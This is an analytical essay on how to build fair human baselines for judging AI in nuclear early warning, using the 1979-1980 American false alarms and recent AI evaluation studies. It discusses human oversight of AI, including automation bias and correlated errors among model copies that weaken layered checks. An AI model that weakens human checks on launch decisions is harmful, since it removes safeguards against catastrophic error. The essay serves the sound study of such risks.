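# Human baselines for judging whether AI decisions are safer: the evidence from nuclear near misses

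## How a missile warning becomes a decision, and where AI could enter

A human baseline is an estimate of how well people perform a task, used to judge an AI system that might perform it instead. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and machines that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Much of the evidence for a human baseline in this area comes from near misses, events that could have led to disaster but did not. Many began with a false warning, a sensor or computer report of an attack that was not happening.

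People draw opposite lessons from the same close calls. Some conclude that humans are too fallible to trust with missile warnings, and that a machine that erred less often would make everyone safer. They can point to operators' slips and to November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. Others conclude that only humans deserve the trust, because machines raised the false alarms and people disbelieved them, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Keating (2026) remarks in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who ask for a "human in the loop" presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

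A missile warning passes through many people with different jobs before a leader hears of it. Both readings simplify this to one person, "the human", making one choice. Anyone comparing humans with AI has to specify which job they mean.

### From the sensor to the president

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives a detailed unclassified account of the American procedure. Its times are model estimates for the mid-1980s, not official figures. Present procedures may differ, but missile flight times, which depend mostly on physics, set the outer limit.

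The first sign of a launch is the heat of the burning rocket motor, which infrared satellites detect. Within about 30 seconds, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch. A fuller report with the launch point and direction follows about 90 seconds later. Computers at a ground station process the signal and send it to the command posts. There were four: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which was responsible for the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that center's underground alternate in Maryland. By about two and a half minutes after launch, the system has labeled the event a threat or no threat.

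A duty officer at any of the four posts can then call a Missile Display Conference. The participants are the duty officers, who mostly check the warning. They telephone the sensor sites to ask whether the launch appears on the sites' own screens. Specialists at NORAD check whether the object is one of the thousands already in orbit, whether the sun is active, and whether intelligence had word of a test. NORAD's commander ends the conference by judging whether there is a threat. Forces can start to react even at this stage. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written on June 6, 1980, reports that staff kept a false warning that afternoon from reaching the next stage, but some bomber crews still scrambled and started their engines, while the airborne command post stayed where it was.

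If the check does not rule out the threat, NORAD's commander convenes a Threat Assessment Conference, which adds senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can order steps to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. Bombers that take off fly to holding positions and can turn back, whereas a missile cannot be recalled once fired. A real launch can trigger the conference if its trajectory looks threatening. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported one such case, from a night in March 1980, to the president's national security adviser. Launches from the Kurile Islands area were not unusual, but one missile's predicted "fan" included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the officers moved up to a threat assessment.

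The Missile Attack Conference brings in the president and all the senior officials. NORAD's commander reports high or low confidence that the attack is real. Marsh is not quite consistent about whether low confidence is enough to convene this conference, but she is clear that nobody had convened one by 1985.

How long the president has to decide depends on the type of missile. A land-based missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one takes about 9 to 12. Marsh subtracts the time needed for detection, for the conferences and for carrying out a launch order. She estimates that carrying out the order takes three minutes if everything works, and more realistically six, to allow for shock, confusion and denial among the people who receive it.

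| Second type of sensor confirms | Time to carry out the order | President's time, land-based missile (30-minute flight) | President's time, submarine missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 minutes after launch | 3 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 9.5 minutes after launch | 3 minutes | 17.5 minutes | none |
| 5.5 minutes after launch | 6 minutes | 17.5 minutes | none |
| 9.5 minutes after launch | 6 minutes | about 14 minutes | none |

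"None" here means only that no time is left to fire American land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. A president can always wait longer. Doing so may mean losing those missiles and perhaps some command posts, but submarines at sea and bombers already in the air would remain.

### Launch on warning and the second sensor

Launch on warning is the policy of firing in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead lands. Writers use the term loosely, but Marsh reserves it for a launch based on one kind of sensor, with low confidence. When two kinds of sensor agree and confidence is high, she calls it "launch under attack". By her account, the United States had the more demanding policy, launch under attack.

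The requirement for two kinds of sensor goes by the name dual phenomenology. Satellites register heat and radars register a solid object in flight, so a natural event that deceives one (sunlight off a cloud, say) should leave the other untouched. Marsh puts numbers on the benefit. False indications had reached a threat assessment about once a year. Under launch on warning, then, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war could be as short as one year, if the alarm lasted long enough and a president chose to act on it. This is a lower bound and she says so. For two sensors she supposes that false alarms arrive at random, at a rate λ of one a year in total, and asks how likely a second alarm is to begin within 27 minutes of the first. That window is a 30-minute flight less the three minutes in which both alarms must persist while crews launch. The probability is

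1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk = 27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00005,

where k is the window and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. Such a coincidence would come about once in 19,500 years.

This very large improvement depends almost entirely on the two alarms being independent. They are independent when the cause is sunlight on a cloud, but not when a fault occurs after the point where the data streams meet. As Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* about the 1979 incident, a realistic training tape contains, by design, all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. The satellite and radar data then match because both come from the same tape. In the false alarms of those years, the useful check was a cruder one. Calls to the sensor sites established that the screens there showed no launch.

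### Two ways to be wrong

A warning system can fail in two ways. A wrong launch is using nuclear weapons in response to a false warning, and a missed attack is dismissing a true warning as false. Marsh treats these as the two error types of a statistical test and concludes that lowering the probability of one must raise the probability of the other.

Officers see evidence of varying strength, and some false warnings look stronger than some true ones would. With the evidence fixed, anyone can adjust only how much of it to require before acting. Requiring more lets through fewer false warnings but also fewer true ones, and requiring less lets through more of both. Marsh states this without exceptions, which goes a little too far, because better evidence, such as a report from a second sensor, can reduce both errors at once. But the second sensor reports three to seven minutes after the first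 evaluation, and with a submarine missile the president doesn't have those minutes. Some of the protection against a wrong launch therefore still makes a missed attack more likely.

Calling a system "safer" is meaningless unless we count both wrong launches and missed attacks. A program that dismissed every warning would never cause a wrong launch, but it would be useless as a warning system because it would miss every real attack.

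### The steps a machine could take over

Delegation here means giving a machine a task in the decision process. Six tasks in the sequence above could be delegated: detection, data fusion, assessment, advice, decision and execution.

Existing detection systems are semi-automated and rely on operators to interpret what comes in (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Computers have also long been used for fusing, the merging of many sensors' reports into one picture. In Marsh's day they tried to combine several satellites' reports into a single message, with mixed results. One launch could appear as two if a satellite and a radar reported different locations for it,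 and four or five missiles amid debris could look like thirty. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit now plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

Assessment is harder than detection. Detecting a launch depends on sensor data, but judging whether a warning signals a real attack also depends on politics, the other side's habits, and whether someone is running a training tape. Lin thinks an AI that integrated all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the November 1979 tape for a real attack. This is an untested judgment about a hypothetical system, and a designer could reply that the system should also query the sensor sites. Still, it identifies an advantage the officers had, which was their ability to check sources outside the data stream.

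Advice means drawing up the options that a leader chooses among. Language models could enter here without any formal place in the chain, by shaping the analyses that staff officers read. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives this possibility as a reason for testing such models.

In every arrangement that Lin knows of, a national leader still gives the launch order, and a chain of people authenticates it and carries it out. He writes that there has been no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. Strategists do debate the idea, though. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

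Even if the last two steps stay human, AI in the earlier steps would affect how people carry them out. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports and overlook what it does not flag. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. He adds that leaders may not even know that AI has shaped the information they see. Participants in a workshop that led to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) pointed to a considerable literature in which people follow machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to. They also worried that skills fade with disuse. An officer who has spent years confirming a reliable system's assessments may be worse at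 recognizing a wrong one than a predecessor who had to make the assessments unaided.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel have not. The July 2026 version of the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the wording of these statements varies. The United States promises a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, and "informing" could include the earlier steps of assessment and advice. The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons. Britain promises "human political control".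 Russia says that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges the others to endorse it. The states have not agreed on definitions of these terms. Governments have readily disavowed machine launch but have made no formal commitment to renounce it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

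Informed observers disagree about whether AI is used in the earlier steps. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command and control. The workshop participants had already concluded that AI was in use there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate it, while Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), thought the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses less priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in cybersecurity. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. The workshop's summary counts older rule-based programs that merge warning data as "classic AI", and by that definition AI has been used in nuclear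 command for a long time. The rest of the disagreement comes from secrecy. Lin observes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

The workshop, which the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington in February 2025, brought together 30 people from government, think tanks, universities and philanthropy. They knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to extend AI in nuclear command and control. They also knew of no American guidance for comparing such a proposal with a change in doctrine, or another non-AI measure, that might give a president the same extra minutes at less risk. The meeting was unclassified, so a classified standard may exist that the participants could not mention or had never seen. If no such standard exists, officials considering an AI system for assessment or advice have no agreed measure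 of how well people now do that work.

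## What a fair human baseline has to match

Such a measure would have to weigh wrong launches against missed attacks, since the two errors differ in how often they could happen and how much harm they would do. The standard tool is expected harm: multiply the number of occasions for an error by the chance of making it and by the damage it does, then add up the errors. For one year of warnings,

H = F × w × L + T × m × D

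- H is the expected harm per year, in any unit that suits, such as deaths.
- F is the number of false warnings per year.
- w is the probability that a false warning ends in a wrong launch.
- L is the harm that a wrong launch would do, including the other side's retaliation.
- T is the expected number of true warnings per year.
- m is the probability that whoever judges a true warning dismisses it as false.
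- D is the extra harm that follows from the dismissal, beyond what the attack would do anyway.

F, T, L and D are the same for people and an AI that face the same warnings, and only w and m differ. The AI is safer when the harm it prevents by launching wrongly less often, F × (the fall in w) × L, exceeds the harm it adds by missing more attacks, T × (the rise in m) × D.

This example uses Marsh's figure of one false warning a year that reached a threat assessment; the other numbers are invented. If people would turn one in 10,000 of these warnings into a wrong launch, and an AI one in 100,000, the AI would prevent 0.00009 wrong launches a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year and that a missed attack does as much harm as a wrong launch. The AI's advantage would then vanish if its miss rate for real attacks were nine percentage points higher than people's.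 If the chance of attack were one in 100, a difference of 0.9 points would be enough.

The real inputs are hard to determine. Nobody has seen a wrong launch, so w has to come from indirect evidence, and T is a political judgment. People dispute D even in principle, so they can agree on every error rate and still disagree about which system is safer. Submarines at sea would survive a missed attack, so someone who thinks prompt retaliation saves no lives would set D near zero. A strategist who thinks weak warning invites attack would set D high and raise T as well.

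A false warning has to get past the duty officers, the senior officers and the president before it becomes a wrong launch, so w is not one person's error rate. An AI that took over assessment would change the first step directly and the later ones by influencing what leaders believed about a warning it had endorsed.

Error rates can be compared only when they cover the same warnings. Suppose existing software correctly discards ninety-nine of a hundred false warnings and passes the one hard case to officers, who get such cases wrong half the time. A new AI judges all hundred and always gets the hard one wrong but the rest right. The AI's error rate is 1 percent and the officers' is 50 percent, yet over the same hundred warnings the AI makes twice as many mistakes, on average, as the software and officers together.

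### Which people

Testers should aim to estimate a counterfactual baseline, which is what people would have done in the AI's situation, with the same information, time and authority. Authority matters because jobs in the chain of command differ. Testers who scored an AI on whether it recommends a launch, and a duty officer on whether she calls a conference, would be comparing two different decisions.

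Ability varies widely even within one profession. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, includes a small experiment in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Familiarity with the code presumably explains much of the gap between contractors and maintainers. An officer who has spent years at one post and knows how sunlight affects a particular satellite's readings may have a similar advantage over a new arrival.

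Recent AI evaluations use very different groups of people as baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with the range of ordinary human ability. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The AI's result would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

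*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them, uses a much stronger human baseline. For eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison favors the humans because it sets their best attempt against an average over the model's runs. The humans cost about $9,100 per run, compared with $282 for the model.

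A representative sample suits a claim about general intelligence, and a best attempt suits a claim that AI has overtaken the experts. Neither suits a command post, where an AI that took over the task would replace whoever happened to be on duty. Most adults will never hold that job, and nobody can pick the best officer after seeing how the shift turned out.

The average error rate across all those people matters more than the typical rate, because a few weak crews can account for most of the risk. Suppose ninety-nine crews in a hundred would wrongly endorse one false warning in 100,000, while the hundredth would endorse one in 100. The average is then about one in 9,100, and the weak crew accounts for about nine tenths of it. A study of twenty crews would probably not include a crew that weak.

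### Time, information and tools

How well people score can depend heavily on the conditions of the test, even in a task far removed from missiles. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about pictures, each with two possible answers, under four sets of conditions. In the hardest, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Accuracy rose from 67 percent in the hardest condition to 81 percent in the easiest. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the people tested in the hardest condition and 6 beat those tested in the easiest.

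Information also helped more when people had more time. Reading the question first added 5.2 points for people who could take their time looking at the picture, but only 1.8 points for those who had just a glimpse. For a warning officer, the nearest equivalent would be background knowledge, such as word of a scheduled missile test. An experiment with pictures can't establish that the pattern carries over to warning officers, but if it does, such knowledge helps them least when they have the least time.

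More time can also reverse the ranking of humans and AI. In RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI research tasks, the AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind them at eight, according to *K-Bench* (2026). Marsh estimates that a president would have anywhere from no time to about twenty minutes to decide, depending on the missile. A single error rate for presidents would average over situations in which people may perform very differently.

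Tools, such as the ability to zoom in on an image, are easy to overlook. One set of picture questions in HumanVQA asks about tiny details in large images. The set's creators had reported human accuracy of 99 percent, but Kang and colleagues measured 61 percent in their easiest condition. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different questions and answer formats. Still, Kang's participants saw each image at a fixed size, and some details may have been too small to make out. Kang and colleagues advise testers either to let people zoom in or to label the human score as limited by the display.

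Warning officers can telephone the sensor sites, and in the American false alarms those calls exposed the error. A simulation that showed officers the central display but didn't let them call anyone would measure only how well they read that display. It would overstate their error rate and make an AI look better by comparison. A test would be unfair to the AI if the officers could call the sites but the AI could not query them, because the AI's builders could change that design choice.

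Crisis conditions are the hardest to match. No laboratory can reproduce the shock of believing that one's own city will be destroyed in twenty minutes, so people will probably perform better in a calm test than they would in a real crisis. The AI does not panic, but its developers have no data from a real nuclear attack to test it on, and a crisis could produce patterns of sensor readings unlike anything in its training. Calm tests therefore overstate how well both would perform, by unknown amounts.

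### What published evaluations report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It incorporates requirements for human baselines that Wei and co-authors published in 2025. The standard calls for a sample large enough for the comparison, ideally set by a statistical calculation made in advance. Reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, because "expert" can mean almost anything. Reports should also include a margin of uncertainty for the human score, any differences between the human and AI tests, the time allowed, the resources available and the incentives to do well.

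The last item is there because bored or hurried participants score below their ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a baseline that is too low for this reason makes an AI look more dangerous than it is. In their field, that error leads to excess caution. But when the question is whether to hand a human task to a machine, the same error makes the machine look safer than it is and so encourages misplaced confidence.

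Published evaluations fall well short of these requirements. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests that ask questions about pictures. Fifty-two give no human baseline, another 28 give a human score without the number of participants, and only one states a time limit. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues note, but readers cannot tell because the details are missing.

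Developers' own safety reports were also patchy, at least in early 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three of the more detailed ones against STREAM, which came out after those reports. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added them from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But the comparison was uneven on a virology test, where the experts had to find every correct answer and the model had only to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 percent on the easier version of that test and 44 percent on the harder one.

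The AI side of the comparison is often weak too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined more than 12,000 papers that test language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best then available. The gap was about a third wider than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. It was much smaller among papers that state when the testing took place. Citing an old result as evidence of how "AI" compares with people may therefore underrate current systems. For nuclear command, though, the relevant system is the version a military would approve and install, not the best public model.

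### One officer, a crew or the whole chain

The choice of unit can matter more than any of these conditions. Suppose three people check every warning, and each wrongly endorses a false one time in ten. Any of them can stop it, so a false warning gets through only if all three fail. If their errors are independent, this happens

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same faulty display, they fail together, and the figure is one in ten. Three checks are then worth no more than one.

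Even a rare shared fault can cause most of the cases in which all three people fail together. If a fault misleads everyone in one of every hundred false warnings, and the remaining errors are independent, with each person still failing one time in ten overall, then all three fail together about once in 93 false warnings. That is more than ten times as often as if all their errors were independent.

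If any one person can stop a warning, adding checkers also makes it more likely that a true warning will be dismissed. The table assumes that each checker dismisses a true warning one time in ten as well.

| Rule for passing a warning on | Error | Independent errors | Shared fault in 1 of 100 cases | Errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must endorse it | False warning passes | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
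| All three must endorse it | True warning stopped | 27% | 26% | 10% |
| Two of three must endorse it | Either error | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |

An AI that endorses one false warning in fifty is five times better than any single officer. It is twenty times worse than three independent officers who must all agree, and about twice as bad as the three if they occasionally share a fault. If the officers' errors are fully shared, the AI is five times better than the whole crew. Even a careful study of individual officers could not show which of these three crew comparisons applies.

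The AI may also run as several copies, and copies of one model come close to sharing all their errors. By a standard formula, k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had errors correlated at about 0.68. That made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and as a group they did no better than one agent alone.

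Buying models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so some of the shared errors could be cases where the models only disagreed with the majority. But Kohli also found the equivalent of about two independent judges on a second kind of task, which had fixed correct answers.

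The same pattern appears in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Better models may not reduce this correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more errors in common.

Measuring how often pairs of checkers err together doesn't establish how often all of them do. If three checkers each fail one time in ten and every pair is independent, all three could still fail together anywhere from never to once in a hundred times. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and shows its practical effect. All 67 models tested failed together on 5.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent.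 The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. A warning system's safety depends on how often all its checkers fail at once, and measuring that rate takes many trials.

Human checks are not independent either. Using answers from an existing dataset, Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences are equivalent to four to six independent judges, which is better than the models. Officers in a warning conference are probably less independent than the people in that dataset. They have had similar training, look at displays fed by the same sensors, and hear one another's opinions, and a junior officer may hesitate to contradict a general. Measuring the difference would require crews to judge the same warnings separately.

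If three officers read the same screen, an error on it can mislead all of them, however good their judgment is. An officer who telephones a radar site gets information that a fault in the central computer cannot have altered. A fair baseline therefore has to describe the sources each check relies on as well as count the people.

### People who already work with machines

No one in this chain works unaided, so the alternative to a new AI is people with the machines they already have. Crediting the AI with removing false tracks that existing software already removes counts that benefit twice. Blaming people for false warnings that a computer fault produced adds the machine's errors to the human baseline. Even Jaffe and Sherburn's experts, who could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, had an AI model write and run all their code.

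The new system would probably include people too. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should test people and AI as a team, because the usual comparison of AI against humans doesn't measure how the team performs. Their main worry is that such comparisons steer developers toward replacing workers, but the point about measurement holds without it. They still see a use for testing an AI alone as a cheap first screen, and would save expensive trials with real participants for systems close to deployment.

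They also collect evidence that a team's performance can't be inferred from how well its members perform separately. In one study they cite, people working with AI appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. In another, adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. A third found that improving the AI's own accuracy can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. Whether AI helps or hurts a team depends on the task and the design, so an estimate for a warning post would have to come from warning officers using the actual system.

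One reason is that an AI's advice affects how officers judge a warning. An officer who knows that an AI has already endorsed a warning has good grounds to take it more seriously, and automation bias may add to that. Either way, her judgment is no longer independent of the AI's. Suppose that she and the AI, working separately, would each endorse one false warning in ten. If their errors were independent, both would endorse one in a hundred. If she instead follows the AI half the time and judges independently the rest, the share that both endorse rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055, or about one in eighteen. Multiplying the AI's error rate by that of officers who had never worked with it would therefore understate the pair's failure rate more than fivefold.

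## Official records of the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Declassified memoranda and a Senate report record in unusual detail, in places minute by minute, how warning officers worked with their machines during six American alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. Much of this record comes from two men. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the Pentagon's command center connected him by phone when it called a Threat Assessment Conference. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the alarms to Carter afterwards. Both wrote in secret and within days of the events, which makes candor more likely, but Brown was responsible for the system he was reporting on.

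To compare the officers' judgments with an AI's, it is useful to ask what a machine would have concluded about each alarm if it had seen only the processed warning on the display, without the officers' other sources. No such machine existed, so the answers below are inferences from what the displays showed.

### A radar track off Oregon, October 3, 1979

In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had brought him into a conference at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The duty officer should technically have started a "NUCFLASH" call, which would have added Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, the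 predicted time of impact was passing, and the duty officer decided against the call.

So he departed from procedure, and he was right. A machine that followed the procedure exactly would have alerted the country's most senior defense officials to a missile that did not exist, but a machine could also have applied both of his checks, since neither needed much judgment. However, checking by waiting for the impact uses up all the warning time.

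Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. "High confidence" seems to have meant only that the equipment was working, not that an attack was coming. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with the same high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit.

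Nobody was sure at the time what the Oregon radar had detected. Two days later Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no sign of a malfunction. He wrote that a falling Soviet space object now looked "less probable" as the cause, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. He thought the cause might never be known. A year later Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, blamed a rocket body in low orbit that was close to re-entry. The two senators, who had investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, may have drawn on later analysis, but they gave the explanation in one sentence, without evidence.

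### A test attack on live screens, November 9, 1979

The November alarm was far larger. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent Brzezinski the account that Brown had written for Carter. A test scenario of a mass attack appeared on NORAD's warning display, and the computer automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference.

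According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) noticed inconsistencies within sixty seconds. They received data from some sensors directly rather than through NORAD's computer. Staff at NORAD began to doubt the warning after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

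The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times: three minutes of test data, and eight minutes before NORAD declared itself confident that no attack was under way. The two accounts may use different start or end points. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This contradicts both accounts, and the headline appears to be missing the word "no".

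*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how displays at several command posts simultaneously showed an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. The displays alone would have convinced almost anyone. A machine that received only the displays would very probably have reported a real attack, as Lin expected an AI to do. A machine also connected to the direct sensor lines would have received the same conflicting data as the officers.

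It is still unclear how the test data reached the live display. Newspapers reported at the time that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display. The State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake and that there had been no operator error. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

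Whichever account is correct, an earlier human decision made the accident possible. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing. Its officers told Senator Hart that the request had failed for lack of funds, so the tests ran on the computer used for missile warning. Recording November 1979 in a table of errors as "operator slip" or "computer fault" would imply more certainty about the cause than the general in charge had, and would omit the lack of funds.

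Accounts also conflict on how US forces responded. Ten fighters took off, and so did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president or Brown on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that both forces were on full alert. Brown was much closer to the event, but he had reason to play it down. The later writers may have confused November 1979 with June 1980, when bomber crews did board their planes.

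### Soviet launches near the Kuriles, March 15, 1980

On the evening of March 14, Washington time, the sensors worked correctly, but the projected track of one of several Soviet missiles briefly included North America. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30. At 9:32 the Pentagon and NORAD convened the Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. By 9:37 the officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

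Odom thought the officers might have been able to avoid the conference but had been prudent to convene it. He counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four, launched from submarines as part of troop training. For those few minutes, reporting a possible threat was reasonable for the officers and would have been reasonable for a machine that received only the projected track. It would be unfair to score this alarm as an error by either, because the evidence justified a warning at 9:32, though no longer at 9:37.

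### A failing circuit, May 28 to June 6, 1980

The last three alarms had a common source, a minicomputer at NORAD that turned warning data into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages constantly to check the lines, and the fields for the number of attacking missiles normally contained zeros. A failing circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Brown described the results to Carter on June 7 in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The officers recognized an anomaly, nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

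The June 3 false warning was worse. The sequence below takes its starting time from Hart and Goldwater and most of its intervals from Brown. A NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, agrees with it to within about a minute on the steps it gives times for.

- **2:26 a.m., Washington time.** SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches.
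- **By 2:28.** SAC sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.
- **2:32.** SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:38.** The Pentagon's display, blank until then, showed 200 missiles. The duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. Shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
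- **2:58.** The Threat Assessment Conference that followed came to an end, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had recognized the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason depends on independent data, but the other two were visible on the displays. A machine that compared the displays at all four posts could probably have recognized the fault. It would have had more difficulty if it had watched only SAC's screen, where the count jumped, disappeared and came back ten times larger.

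The boards that displayed the computer's missile counts also displayed the direct sensor indications, so the officers could see the most important evidence without using a telephone. Brown reported that the absence of any such indications made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning. Telephone calls helped the posts compare information, but according to these documents, the direct sensor data helped more.

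NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles, because they received their data by a different route. This made NORAD a good independent check, but its staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. They later installed a display to show this.

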